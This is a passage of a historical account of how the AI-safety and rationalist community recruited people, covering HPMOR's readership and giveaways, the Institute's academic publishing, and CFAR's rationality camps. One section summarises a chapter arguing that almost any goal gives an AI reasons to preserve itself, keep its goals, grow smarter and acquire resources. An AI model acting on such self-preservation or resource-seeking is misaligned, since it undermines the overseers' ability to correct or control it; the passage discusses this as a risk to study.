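Newcomers would probably miss these parallels, but the story's moral attitude is hard to overlook. It treats death as an enemy and holds that anyone who sees a way to save the world should try it without waiting for permission. Mikhail Samin, who later printed the book in Russian, thought this attitude did more to bring readers into AI safety than anything they learned from the plot. For readers who wanted a story about AI, Yudkowsky recommended *Friendship is Optimal*, written by another author, in which an AI runs a My Little Pony online game. He described it as "more AI than cogpsych".

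The economist James Miller, who had donated to the Institute, discussed the strategy in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*. He called HPMOR excellent marketing for an idea that sounds like pseudoscience, because readers might learn good reasoning before they encountered it. He also called it "profoundly arrogant" to assume that people who became more rational would come to agree with Yudkowsky, though he thought Yudkowsky was right.

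### Readers, reviews and donations

The best early evidence that the story, which Yudkowsky wrote largely in his spare time, brought in money comes from Muehlhauser. In the same video, he estimated that HPMOR had brought in perhaps a quarter or a fifth of the money from the Institute's 2011 summer fundraiser. He said it had also brought "several valuable new people" into the community, and that he had expected neither result. If donors met the fundraiser's $125,000 target, the story's share was between $25,000 and about $31,000, or 5 to 6 percent of what the Institute spent in a year.

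The estimate is rough, though. Muehlhauser did not explain how he reached it, and a donor who mentioned the story may have known the Institute for years. Some donors may have given that summer because they liked the latest chapters, but would otherwise have given later. Muehlhauser's surprise counts slightly in the estimate's favour, since he had no earlier prediction to defend.

Nobody knows how many people read the story. Gwern, a LessWrong member known for his statistical work, downloaded its FanFiction.Net reviews during a long gap between chapters in 2012. A reader who checked his data found that 6,838 accounts had written at least one. About 9,600 accounts had marked the story as a favourite, and 8,600 followed it for updates. Gwern pointed to a rule of thumb that only one in a hundred viewers visibly takes part. Applied to the reviewers, this would suggest nearly 700,000 readers. The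 true number at the time could have been much lower, because people who stay for dozens of chapters are probably far more likely to write a review than people who watch a short video.

The total number of reviews is even harder to interpret. Readers had written over 3,000 within two months and nearly 33,000 by early 2017, but many wrote more than one. They also tended to write reviews when they reached the latest chapter, so that chapter kept collecting them until Yudkowsky posted the next. Gwern later tried to estimate when reviewers stopped coming back, and found that they seemed to drop out faster later in the story.

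Another LessWrong member argued that if HPMOR was a recruiting tool, it should be judged by how many readers joined LessWrong rather than by how many it had. Gwern suggested looking for reviewers' usernames among LessWrong accounts and checking which chapter had come out just before each person registered. This would have missed anyone who used a different name on each site, and some of the people it found might have discovered LessWrong without the story. LessWrong's own surveys simply asked members about it.

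### Fans and critics

Daniel Snyder reported in *The Atlantic* in 2011 that HPMOR had caused an uproar on fan fiction message boards, where some readers thought it brilliant and others thought it an insult to Rowling's books. Some readers loved it enough to write their own versions, and a collection listed on TV Tropes' fan-written page about HPMOR contains 96 stories based on it. Volunteers also recorded an audiobook, which was a finalist for the Parsec Awards in 2012 and 2015.

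Reviewers outside fan fiction were often enthusiastic about the story. The legal scholar William Baude, writing for *The Washington Post*, called it the best Harry Potter book ever written. Whelan, in *Vice*, found it brilliantly written but wondered whether it was an academic exercise or a way to spread a belief system. *The Atlantic* quoted praise from David Brin, an award-winning science-fiction author.

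The story even reached people who disliked fan fiction. *Review of Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2015) came from one such reader, who had followed the story for over three years but could hardly remember most of it, and thought it would have worked better over a shorter period. Serial publication kept people talking between chapters, but it also gave them years to forget the lessons the story was meant to teach.

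Many critics strongly disliked Harry. Amanda Silberling of *TechCrunch* called the story entertaining but also "really tedious", and compared him to Sheldon Cooper, the know-it-all sitcom physicist. Yudkowsky had warned readers that Harry's actions were not always lessons in wisdom. On a community wiki page, *Methods of Rationality (Fanfiction)*, Yudkowsky, 75th and colleagues write that Harry has about the skill of an eighteen-year-old Yudkowsky, "massively flawed but still pretty darned impressive". The plot supports this defence, because Harry trusts his own judgement of Quirrell and so helps Voldemort free one of Voldemort's worst followers from prison. But this happens hundreds of pages in, so readers who give up after a few chapters see only a boy lecturing adults.

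The harshest long review, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review* by the anonymous blogger su3su2u1, gave the story one and a half stars out of five. The blogger admired some of the changes to Rowling's world, including the Interdict of Merlin, but thought that the story taught badly and that Harry was too passive. The blogger also thought that most of the references to science were wrong, although Yudkowsky had promised readers that all the science in the story was real.

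The healing-kit scene keeps that promise, since its percentages come from a published experiment. Elsewhere, Harry learns to transform part of an object by thinking in terms of timeless physics, a speculative theory in which time is not fundamental. Readers without a physics background would have trouble telling how much less support this theory has than the planning fallacy.

Harry also does less science than the title suggests. As TV Tropes notes, he gives up his search for the rules of magic less than a third of the way through. Its contributors defend this by saying that he has found out how dangerous his experiments were, and that Rowling's magic depends too much on jokes and mock Latin to have deeper laws. This makes sense within the story, but in the later parts Harry mostly plots against people instead of testing hypotheses.

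Other readers objected to how the story treats its female characters, especially Hermione. She founds a group to protest that the heroes are nearly always men, and the group fights school bullies. Voldemort then frames her for attempted murder and arranges for a troll to kill her, and Harry's grief drives much of what follows. The story's defenders reply that she leads a long part of it and that her death is temporary. She comes back almost impossible to kill, and Harry expects her to destroy the monsters that guard the wizards' prison. However, while she is dead, Harry and Voldemort decide what she will become.

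Yudkowsky believed that such controversies did harm. In his 2015 note he wrote that his fiction had both helped and hurt public relations, that it attracted people who liked to sneer, and that this harmed the projects associated with him. He called mainstream journalists "seething pools of corruption". He had written an epilogue years before but held it back, partly because it was set in the characters' seventh year at school and would start new arguments.

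### Scott Alexander changes his mind

Several of Yudkowsky's friends and allies gently suggested that fan fiction was a poor use of his time, since he was almost the only person working full time on what they considered humanity's most important problem. One of them was Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In a September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI, Alexander admitted that the doubters had been "wronger than anyone has ever been before".

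Alexander wrote that hundreds of thousands of people had read HPMOR, and that he still met bright students at MIT who worked on AI safety because of it. He said they would credit an adviser in public, then later admit privately that the fan fiction was the reason. He estimated that, at the salaries AI companies were then offering, the story had probably brought Yudkowsky a few billion dollars' worth of free labour.

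The billions are partly a joke, and the figure is only right if these students would otherwise have done nothing for AI safety. Alexander is also unusually likely to meet fans of HPMOR, since his blog and the story share many readers. But the students' embarrassment suggests that counts based on people's own accounts may understate the story's influence. People who hide that influence from colleagues may also leave it out when an employer or researcher asks how they entered the field.

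### Free copies for olympiad contestants

Yudkowsky reported in 2013 that volunteers were already sending free printed copies of the story to talented students in science and mathematics, and he asked readers for testimonials and help with distribution. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes effective altruists' donations, granted $28,000 to print copies for contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad.

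Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, expected mathematics contestants to be the best audience because summer programmes for them already existed and could take in anyone the book inspired. He wanted to give the whole story and not just the first volume, because he thought a full set would feel like a real prize and few people would bother to send for the rest. Owners could also lend it out, as he had lent his own printed copy to at least five people.

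Critics disliked spending charitable money on a story that was free online. One suggested printing only the first volume and spending the rest of the money on a podcast and a guide to what readers could do next, because if the gifts failed, the fund would have paid $28,000 for unread books. The critic was pleased to learn that an audiobook already existed. A guide would still have been useful, because an inspired reader in a country without a summer programme might not know whom to contact.

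Years later, another critic complained that nobody had followed up on the recipients. The pandemic kept contestants from gathering for the 2020 olympiad, and Samin, who had no part in the grant, thought the grantee should have returned most of the money. One olympiad medallist saw no value in giving the story to possible AI safety researchers and doubted that medallists were an especially useful group. Another, who had entered the field partly because of HPMOR ten years earlier, thought giving it to medallists was extremely reasonable.

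Alexander later considered paying for copies of the story for students in Bangalore. He knew that a surprising number of people had joined the community through it, and someone had calculated that giving away copies was a very cheap way to recruit more. He turned the project down anyway, because he remembered the reaction to the earlier grant and hated having people angry at him.

### The Russian edition

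Volunteers have translated HPMOR, or parts of it, into at least fourteen languages. Amanda Duregård's Swedish version of the first ten chapters, *Harry Potter och den vetenskapliga metoden* ("Harry Potter and the Scientific Method", 2018), ends with suggestions for further reading. The largest project was Russian. In July 2018 Samin, a former head of Russia's Pastafarian Church, a parody religion, asked the public for about $17,000 to print 1,000 sets of a three-volume edition. He reached the target in thirty hours. By the end of September, 7,278 people had given about $175,000, and for one day the project had been the biggest in Russian crowdfunding history.

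Samin printed 63,010 books. A Russian publisher had asked for permission to sell the story commercially, but Rowling and her agents refused, so Samin had to give away the copies his backers did not take. In December 2022, he reported in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* that 11,000 sets had gone to backers, and he asked for ideas about the rest. He had just sent 400 sets to winners of Russian and international olympiads in subjects such as mathematics, computer science and biology. About 250 of them had also asked for *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Samin said he hoped to interest the winners in effective altruism and AI safety.

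Samin avoided some of the objections to the 2019 grant because he used his backers' money, and later his own, and each winner had asked for the book. Delivery cost about $5 a set. But he too had trouble following up with the students. He eventually had contact details for 1,500 present and former students, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and computer science, but no time to use them. The only follow-up at that point had been an email to those still at school about a fellowship, which a couple of them won. Samin believed that nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had come to the field through HPMOR, though he described this as anecdotal.

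On 1 May 2026 the distributors posted *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*. They had asked recipients for feedback some time after delivery, and Anthropic's AI model Claude had put the results on a web page. More than half of respondents rated the books ten out of ten. The distributors still had 5,500 sets and again asked what to do with them and with the readers' contact details.

The rating is less impressive than it sounds. The post does not give the number of respondents. Only winners who wanted a Harry Potter story asked for one, and some of them had already read it and wanted a printed copy. People who gave up after a chapter were probably less likely to fill in a form. If one in five recipients replied, for instance, and just over half of those gave the book a ten, the tens would have come from little more than a tenth of all recipients. A high rating for a novel also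 does not imply any interest in AI.

The distributors later bought 1,500 Russian copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of AI, and emailed 1,700 olympiad winners who had already received HPMOR to offer them a free copy. Within a few days they had shipped 173 printed copies and sent 43 electronic ones, so at most about one in eight of the winners had accepted.

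## Papers, edited volumes and visits to universities, 2010 to 2013

A Harry Potter story was unlikely to persuade an established professor to take up a research problem, and in early 2011 the Institute had little else to offer professors. In its first ten years it had not published a paper in any established peer-reviewed journal. That March, Luke Muehlhauser, who was still an outsider, wrote *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* for LessWrong readers, explaining why the Institute should publish in such journals and how.

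### The case for journals

Muehlhauser had read about 80 percent of the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave morally. He concluded that the field had not caught up with Yudkowsky's 2001 thinking on the most important questions. He partly blamed the Institute, which had never explained its ideas in the academics' own language.

He expected several benefits if it did. Many donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would trust the Institute more. It would look less like a cult. When newcomers asked why nobody could simply program an AI to maximise human happiness, staff could hand them a short paper instead of dozens of interlinked blog posts. Critics would point out errors, sometimes correctly. Journals would also reach people like Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who worked on these questions but might never have heard of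 Yudkowsky, or might not want to spend time on work that had not been peer-reviewed.

To show how much rewriting this would take, Muehlhauser used Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a Friendly AI. In the paper, someone who wants a diamond chooses box A over box B, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says the person's "volition" is for box B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had a large literature on this under names such as "informed desires". They would say that the person wants the diamond as an end, wants box A only as a means, and is mistaken about the means.

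Yudkowsky also used "extrapolation" to mean working out how people's ultimate desires would change if, for example, they had grown up together for longer. Muehlhauser thought that no mainstream journal would accept the paper if it blended these two ideas without justification. A reviewer would have had good grounds for objecting, because telling someone where the diamond is doesn't change what they ultimately want, whereas an AI would need some standard for deciding which changes to their ultimate wants are improvements.

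Muehlhauser admitted that he had never published in a philosophy journal himself. A commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, asked whether anyone who wrote such a paper would also have to write a separate essay for readers who actually wanted to understand it. Another commenter answered that academic prose was much easier to follow than Yudkowsky's.

### The case against, and how well it holds up

That April, Muehlhauser listed counterarguments in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that web articles seemed to get more attention than journal articles, which took a lot of time, money and expertise. He also wrote that reviewers were biased, that journals disliked novelty, and that it was easier to do what Carl Shulman was doing and influence academics who already knew how to publish. The list was so short that a reader asked whether a proper argument would follow, and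 Muehlhauser said probably not. By December he had added the publication delay of four months to two years to his reasons.

Muehlhauser described the Polymath Project as a better model. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved a harder problem than the one he had set. Muehlhauser thought the LessWrong discussions of decision theory had worked the same way, though more slowly. But Gowers had a Fields Medal, and another medallist, Terence Tao, joined on the first day. The Institute could not count on such people joining its discussions, and it published partly to attract them.

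His claim about readers was partly right. One commenter, who still favoured mainstream publication, had just read a dissertation from Rutgers, then ranked second in the world for philosophy. It named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which no journal had published. Another reader checked Google Scholar and found that Yudkowsky's two chapters in a 2008 academic book had overtaken his much older online guide to Bayes' theorem in citations. A mathematician added that colleagues were more likely to open a free online paper if they knew a good journal had accepted it. The popularity of web articles is a reason to put papers online, but an author can usually do that and still publish in a journal.

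Peer review did take time, but Muehlhauser counted all revision as waste. One commenter replied that reviewers' detailed criticisms usually turn a pretty good paper into a really good one and stop authors from misrepresenting their opponents. Others brought up Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, and simply posted his work online. But a forecast about superhuman machines couldn't be checked line by line as Perelman's colleagues could check his proof, so a busy outsider had more reason to ask whether reviewers had approved it.

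It is harder to judge how hostile reviewers were, because a list of published papers leaves out the rejected ones. Several journals and books accepted the Institute's work over the next two years, but most had invited papers on this subject.

### Forecast and result

Some supporters expected enormous returns from papers. After one of the Institute's rationality camps in 2011, a participant estimated how much a dollar spent on them would reduce the risk from AI. The estimate assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that 100 good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade 30% of AI researchers to take safety seriously. It also assumed that one researcher, chosen at random, would make the decisive discovery, and that humanity would survive if this researcher was careful. The reduction per dollar is then 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × $100,000), or three in a billion. With seven billion people alive, that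 comes to about 21 expected lives per dollar. (The participant wrote "a little over two", apparently misplacing a decimal point.)

The participant was right to be suspicious of such a large number, because the 30% was a guess. The plan would also have cost $10 million, about twenty times the Institute's annual spending at the time.

The Institute was far short of 100 papers. It counted five peer-reviewed works for 2000 to 2011. Yudkowsky wrote four of them, the only ones by staff, and the research associate Daniel Dewey wrote the fifth. Three of the five were chapters in academic books, and two were papers at a 2011 conference on general AI.

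The Institute forecast eight papers for 2012, and eight appeared, but only four of them, all journal articles, were on the original list. The other four on the list, all chapters in edited books, slipped to 2013 or later, and four unlisted conference papers made up the number. In this small sample, the journals Muehlhauser had complained about were more punctual than the edited books. The Institute credited four of the year's eight papers to its staff, but Kaj Sotala, who joined the staff only late in the year, wrote or co-wrote three of those.

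Interested readers could still find the ideas during the delay. While reviewers were still considering one of the late chapters, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers for comments on it in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, and a preprint was online by the end of March 2012.

### The argument in academic dress

That chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", opens the main part of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited for Springer. The editors, a computer scientist and three philosophers, wanted to move the subject beyond the "sometimes wild speculations of the blogosphere". The Institute's staff and associates nevertheless wrote four of the 20 chapters.

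In their chapter, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon closely followed his 2011 advice. They began by listing assumptions they would not make, such as that computers would keep getting faster at the same rate or that machines would be conscious. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the resources used, so that critics could not accuse them of imagining a human mind inside a computer. They used the term Friendly AI only near the end. Eight of the chapter's 26 pages are references.

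They were also careful about predicting when human-level AI would arrive. In one simple model, the toss of a weighted coin decides each year whether somebody builds it. If the yearly chance is p, the probability of 56 years without success, roughly the time since the field began, is (1 − p)⁵⁶. This is only 0.3% if the yearly chance is 10%, so the long wait is strong evidence against a chance that high. With a yearly chance of 1%, the probability is about 57%, so the wait is almost no evidence against AI arriving within a century or two. They thought it wrong to be 90% confident either that human-level AI would come by 2100 or that it would not, and they admitted that their estimate was not scientific.

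They then argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to preserve itself, keep its goals unchanged, become more intelligent and acquire resources. They recommended that safety research stay ahead of research on making AI more capable. The Institute's short statement of 2010 had made much the same argument, but an academic could now look up the source for nearly every step.

The book prints responses after most chapters, and Robin Hanson responded to this chapter. He quoted a passage about the danger of powerful machines, replaced the machines with "descendants", and found that it still made sense. He thought the chapter described an old conflict between generations, which gets worse when the world changes faster. He called its remedy "value totalitarianism", because somebody would have to stop every other team from building minds with unapproved values. He doubted that this was possible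 and disliked the concentration of power it would require, but agreed that it deserved consideration.

Muehlhauser and Salamon had replied to an earlier version of this argument in a footnote, saying that past conflicts between generations did not threaten to kill the entire species, and that this one might. This fairly answers the comparison, but it does not address Hanson's worry about power, which applies even if the danger is real.

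On the editors' page for *Singularity Hypotheses*, Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd praised the volume's format of articles with responses. In a review also called *Singularity Hypotheses*, a blogger found the quality very uneven and thought that several chapters resembled cautious versions of LessWrong, while others came from a completely foreign worldview.

Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky took a gentler approach in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", a chapter for a Cambridge handbook that finally came out in 2014. They start with a bank that uses a computer program to judge mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the program never sees an applicant's race. Even so, the program is approving fewer and fewer black applicants. If the program is a complicated neural network, nobody may be able to find out why. With a more transparent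 design, inspectors might discover that it relies on where applicants used to live.

The next example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because a machine whose moves they could predict would have played no better than they did. They knew only its goal. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the makers of a general AI will be in the same position, and so will have to make sure of its aims instead of checking each action in advance. They then ask when a machine would itself deserve moral consideration. Superintelligence comes last, so a philosophy student could read most of the paper without having to believe anything about the Singularity.

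### David Chalmers and the journal debate

In August 2011 the Institute planned to send staff to universities to meet professors. David Chalmers, the philosopher who did most for the subject, had already spoken at its Singularity Summit in New York in 2009. He was well known for his work on consciousness and had been interested in the subject of the Summit since his student days. The invitation led him to develop his ideas about it in a long article, which the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2010. The journal then asked other scholars to respond and gave much of its 2012 volume to their answers.

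In his reply, *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) thanked the contributors for their 26 pieces. He still held that superintelligent systems would exist within centuries unless something specific prevented it. He thought even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, far more than the Institute could employ.

One exchange shows what Muehlhauser had hoped criticism would do. Chalmers had argued that AI would lead to an intelligence explosion if people built it by an "extendible method", one that they or the AI could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, replied that no such method exists if P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Muehlhauser and Salamon answered in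 their chapter that McDermott's definition was too strict. It required each improved program to efficiently solve every problem of a certain size in a very hard class, but a program could fail at that and still vastly outperform people. One of them sent this to McDermott, who agreed. McDermott had also complained that Chalmers never showed that existing methods could be extended far enough, and Muehlhauser and Salamon referred readers to Chalmers on that point.

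Other contributors drew on their own fields. In *The singularity*, Greenfield (2012) offered "reality checks" from neuroscience. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told philosophers and futurists to catch up with the theory of self-improving machines, which he thought was further along than they knew.

When LessWrong readers heard that the journal would devote an issue to responses, one thought it would give junior academics permission to publish on a subject they already cared about. The debate probably did more to give academics that permission than to win converts.

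### Collaborators and refusals

Several academics began to work with the Institute. Bill Hibbard, who had criticised its plans in the days of SL4, published two conference papers on safe AI design in 2012 as a research associate. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote two papers with another associate, Joshua Fox. Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter commented on Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft. In 2011 Muehlhauser had listed the leading researchers in machine ethics. Three people on his list besides Yudkowsky took part in *Singularity Hypotheses*. James Moor was an editor, and Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach wrote responses, Allen's to Yudkowsky's chapter.

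Most of these people had not discovered the subject through the Institute's papers. Hibbard had argued with its members for years, Bostrom had belonged to the extropians list, and Chalmers's interest predated the Institute. The books and special issues mainly gave them a respectable place to continue the discussion. Yudkowsky's later talk at MIT also came about through an existing acquaintance, Scott Aaronson.

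Better presentation did not persuade every reader. One LessWrong commenter had suspected that most academics who refused to read the Institute's work because it lacked peer review would not take it seriously even with peer review. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors called belief in the Singularity "fideistic", meaning based on faith. Horgan and Lanier had said much the same on video.

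In a response to a chapter on machine ethics by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, Jordi Vallverdú agreed that extremely capable machines were plausible, but wrote that there was "not a single concept, line or idea" about ethics in the chapter that he could accept. He held that moral rules come from particular cultures, that no universal values underlie them, and that a creature's values depend on its body. He concluded that machines with different bodies and minds would surely have their own ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm feared the same outcome, but Vallverdú did not see it as a reason to join them.

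## Rationality camps and the Center for Applied Rationality, 2011 to 2026

Some people read the Institute's papers and were still not persuaded. By 2011 Yudkowsky had found that many people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. Anna Salamon volunteered to work out what to do about this, according to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, by Issa Rice and Vipul Naik. In *Comment reply*, a 2022 retrospective, she recalled believing that gaps in people's general reasoning made it hard for them to take the danger seriously. The Institute therefore began to teach reasoning in person.

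### The argument for teaching rationality

The argument for the camps, which Yudkowsky had already relied on in his essays, has four steps:

1. Nobody can learn to control a superhuman AI by trial and error, since one serious mistake could kill everyone.
2. People who work on the problem must therefore get it right by argument, which takes unusually sound reasoning.
3. Sound reasoning is a skill that people can learn.
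4. Some of the able people who learn it will recognise the danger and become researchers or donors.

The claim about trial and error is most convincing for the most powerful machines. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems first, so they do not have to settle everything by argument. The claim also implies that the strategy itself is hard to test. A lawyer who had attended one of the first camps, from which CFAR grew, explained why in a discussion CFAR opened in December 2016. People working on global warming can check the average temperature, and those working on nuclear proliferation can count the warheads they have secured. There is no similar measure of AI risk, so it is hard to tell whether a lesson in reasoning has helped to reduce it.

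*AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) summarised Salamon's argument to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, that thinking about AI requires unusually sound reasoning. She said that even people with very high IQs have biases that are likely to distort their judgement of AI, and that leaders in the field had found it crucial to study and practise overcoming them. But many of those leaders belonged to the community that had formed around this idea, so their testimony is weak evidence.

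A commenter in the 2016 discussion thought that knowledge of the field matters much more than general thinking skill. The commenter argued that the people most likely to affect AI safety know a lot about AI, and that they could hardly have learned it without reasoning fairly well. If they don't know philosophy, the commenter added, they can work with philosophers, as doctors do on medical ethics.

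Another commenter replied with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped discover the planning fallacy. He and a team of experts were preparing a school course on judgement, and they estimated that it would take about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had already known this but had not applied it to his own project. The story supports both commenters, because Kahneman needed a general habit of thought to ask the question and somebody who knew the field to answer it.

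Teaching people to reason better can also make their decisions worse. A commenter on *Comment reply* who knew CFAR's European workshops pointed out that two biases can cancel each other out. Suppose a project costs 40 now and has a 60% chance of being worth 100 later. Its expected value is 60, so it is worth doing. Someone who is both too optimistic and impatient puts the chance at 90% but values the distant reward at only 50. They expect 0.9 × 50 = 45 and correctly go ahead. If a class cures only the optimism, they expect 0.6 × 50 = 30 and give up a good project.

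The last step is also risky for the teachers. If they expect clear thinkers to worry about AI, they may start to treat that worry as a sign of clear thinking. Salamon later concluded that something like this had happened to her.

### The camps of 2011

The Institute rented a place in Berkeley for a summer boot camp and found that the rental included a free week at the start. It used that week, from 28 May to 4 June, for a shorter "mini-camp". It received 112 applications for just over 20 places and accepted 25 people. It told applicants that it was paying for teaching, food and beds in shared rooms because it wanted more rational, effective people who could do research on existential risk, fund that research or influence events in other ways.

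The Institute planned sixteen three-hour sessions for the camp. Eight were on rationality, including rough numerical estimates and the use of Bayes' theorem in daily life. Five were on social effectiveness, including body language and fashion, and three were on existential risk, the danger that had led the Institute to hold the camp.

The boot camp ran from mid-June into August and took at most ten people. One of them, John Faben, described his first classes in a blog post, *The first four days* (2011). He had read all of LessWrong and wanted to learn, but he was hard to convince. He could find little research to support the strong claims made in a class on "non-violent communication", a method of talking about feelings without judging. For "rejection therapy", meant to reduce the fear of being turned down, he asked strangers to swap T-shirts and went into at least three ice cream shops to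 ask for free ice cream. He enjoyed this but doubted it was useful. Muehlhauser had the group practise eye contact by staring at a partner for 15 minutes, and Faben looked away five times.

Salamon's classes were closer to the camp's purpose. In one game, everyone privately guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, such as the year a woman first orbited the Earth. They then shared their guesses and reasons, and guessed again. Faben noticed that he changed his answers too little after hearing other people's.

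He learned more from an exercise on the difference between reasons and justifications. He believed, for example, that the text on his screen was in Arial. A justification would be any argument that it was Arial. His reasons were what had caused the belief, including a memory of disliking the previous typeface and clicking a button to change it. The exercise is useful practice for harder subjects, where people often defend a belief with arguments they thought of only after adopting it.

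Faben was having a wonderful time with ten other bright people, but he was not yet convinced that he would learn much from the lessons. Salamon replied on his blog that he should try to master an exercise before judging it, because it is hard to change how one thinks while wondering whether the class is silly. She added that the Institute was running the camp mostly to learn how to run such camps. Her advice makes sense for a student, but the Institute was also relying on its students to tell it what worked.

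### The one-year comparison

On the last day of the mini-camp, participants answered questions on a scale from zero to ten. The median answer was 10 for whether they were glad they had come, 7.5 for whether their lives would go significantly differently, and 7 for whether they now formed more accurate beliefs. LessWrong readers wanted better evidence, and some thought participants might be mistaking the pleasure of being around impressive people for becoming more impressive themselves.

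Before the camp, Salamon had participants and a control group fill in a long anonymous survey about their income, happiness, anxiety and relationships. Both groups were to fill it in again a year later. She chose to wait a year because better social skills and career plans take time to affect a person's income.

The control group consisted of applicants who had passed the first round of selection but not the last. The organisers had considered choosing participants at random, but took the 25 they most wanted. If these 25 did better over the next year, that might only have been because the organisers had picked the most promising applicants. Salamon had recorded which rejected applicants came closest to getting in. Comparing them with participants who had only just got in would have been fairer, but both groups were probably too small to show anything except a very large effect.

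The second survey was due in the summer of 2012, but Rice and Naik's list of CFAR's studies and annual reviews has no entry for the survey's results. The Institute advertised new camps in March 2012 using the last-day ratings and participants' stories. One participant had sold a company. Another, who had also taught some of the sessions, had gone from 5 hours of research a day to 10. A reader objected that the Institute should have tested people's rationality before and after the camp instead of asking them about it, "otherwise what kind of rationalists are you". The organisers admitted that in their weekly classes, people's ratings of a session hardly varied with how much they visibly enjoyed it.

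### A separate organisation

The founders of the Center for Applied Rationality registered it as a nonprofit called the Feynman Foundation in July 2011 and renamed it a year later. It took over the Institute's rationality training after three more camps between May and July 2012. Two of its early leaders, Julia Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith, joined that year to build an organisation neutral between causes. Leah, who taught there for a year, described her job as teaching "defensive driving for your brain". She knew that some colleagues were there to reduce existential risk, but she had not joined for that reason.

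CFAR's main product was a workshop that lasted four days or slightly longer and cost $3,900. CFAR ran seven in 2013 and nine in 2014. One technique it taught was goal factoring, in which people list the goals behind an action and look for the best way to achieve each. CFAR later applied this technique to its own workshops, suggesting other ways for prospective participants to meet their goals that might save them the fee. Someone who wanted a break from daily life could go camping with friends, someone who wanted to support the rationalist movement could start a local meetup, and someone who wanted to improve a particular skill could write a weekly review of their progress.

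In its early years CFAR told the public that it was studying the long-term effects of its training with randomised controlled trials. Choosing attendees at random would have solved the problem with the 2011 control group. Its next major study, a longitudinal one from 2015, tracked people who attended workshops from February 2014 to April 2015. Such a study can show whether people changed, but not whether the workshop changed them, unless it also tracks similar people who didn't attend. Ambitious people in their twenties often earn more and feel more settled a year later anyway. At the end of 2025, CFAR wrote that randomised trials had still not verified most of its material.

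### Programmes for mathematicians

CFAR also carried out a version of the Institute's 2011 plan to teach talented young mathematicians. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) began in August 2012 at the University of California, Berkeley, as a free eight-day camp for high-school students. It soon grew to nearly two weeks and ran every summer until at least 2019. A European version began later and became independent in 2019.

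Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to effective altruism, gave CFAR about $3.6 million between 2016 and 2020, including $1.2 million for the student programmes and related work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had doubts about CFAR's management and thought CFAR had made "only limited improvements over the last two years". It noted one possible exception, the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR had run in July 2015 and which had been fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI.

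The fellows programme was much more direct than the mini-camp. CFAR and MIRI designed the fifth programme, in August 2019, for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers who were already serious about AI alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human values. Fellows received free food and lodging. For about two weeks they learned CFAR's techniques and MIRI's view of AI, and then spent several days on open research questions with MIRI's staff.

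This was the clearest recruiting success of CFAR's first years, but it is poor evidence for the indirect strategy because the fellows already knew the mathematics and were already interested. MIRI also got to watch them work, which is a good way to choose employees even if the rationality classes taught them nothing.

### Persuasion by self-examination

Salamon's account of a technique she invented, the "internal double crux", shows how recruiting could affect the teaching. She based it on how mathematicians read a textbook. After checking a proof, they may accept that a theorem is true without seeing why it has to be, so they argue with themselves until it seems obvious. In CFAR's version, participants spent about 90 minutes in a conversation between what they believed in words and what they actually expected to happen, often about whether AI risk was real.

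She meant the exercise to improve people's judgement, but she admitted in *Comment reply* that she featured it prominently in the programmes for AI researchers largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She came to suspect that the verbal side tended to overpower the other side, even when it was wrong. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burned out while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he stopped worrying about burnout and went back to the work. He burned out again about a year later, so he may have been right to be reluctant.

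Salamon had hoped that caring about AI would keep the teaching focused on techniques that worked, because only those would help. In practice, she could see within days whether a technique had changed somebody's career plans, but it took years to see whether it had helped with AI safety. Some of the programmes for MIRI's researchers were exceptions, because techniques there could be judged by whether they helped with a real problem.

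### The turn to AI safety

On 3 December 2016, CFAR announced that it would focus on AI safety, because it believed the field needed better collective thinking more than it needed additional supporters. It would concentrate on AI students and researchers, effective altruists choosing careers, and people who wanted to study how thinking works. It would keep running its general workshops, partly because it needed the income.

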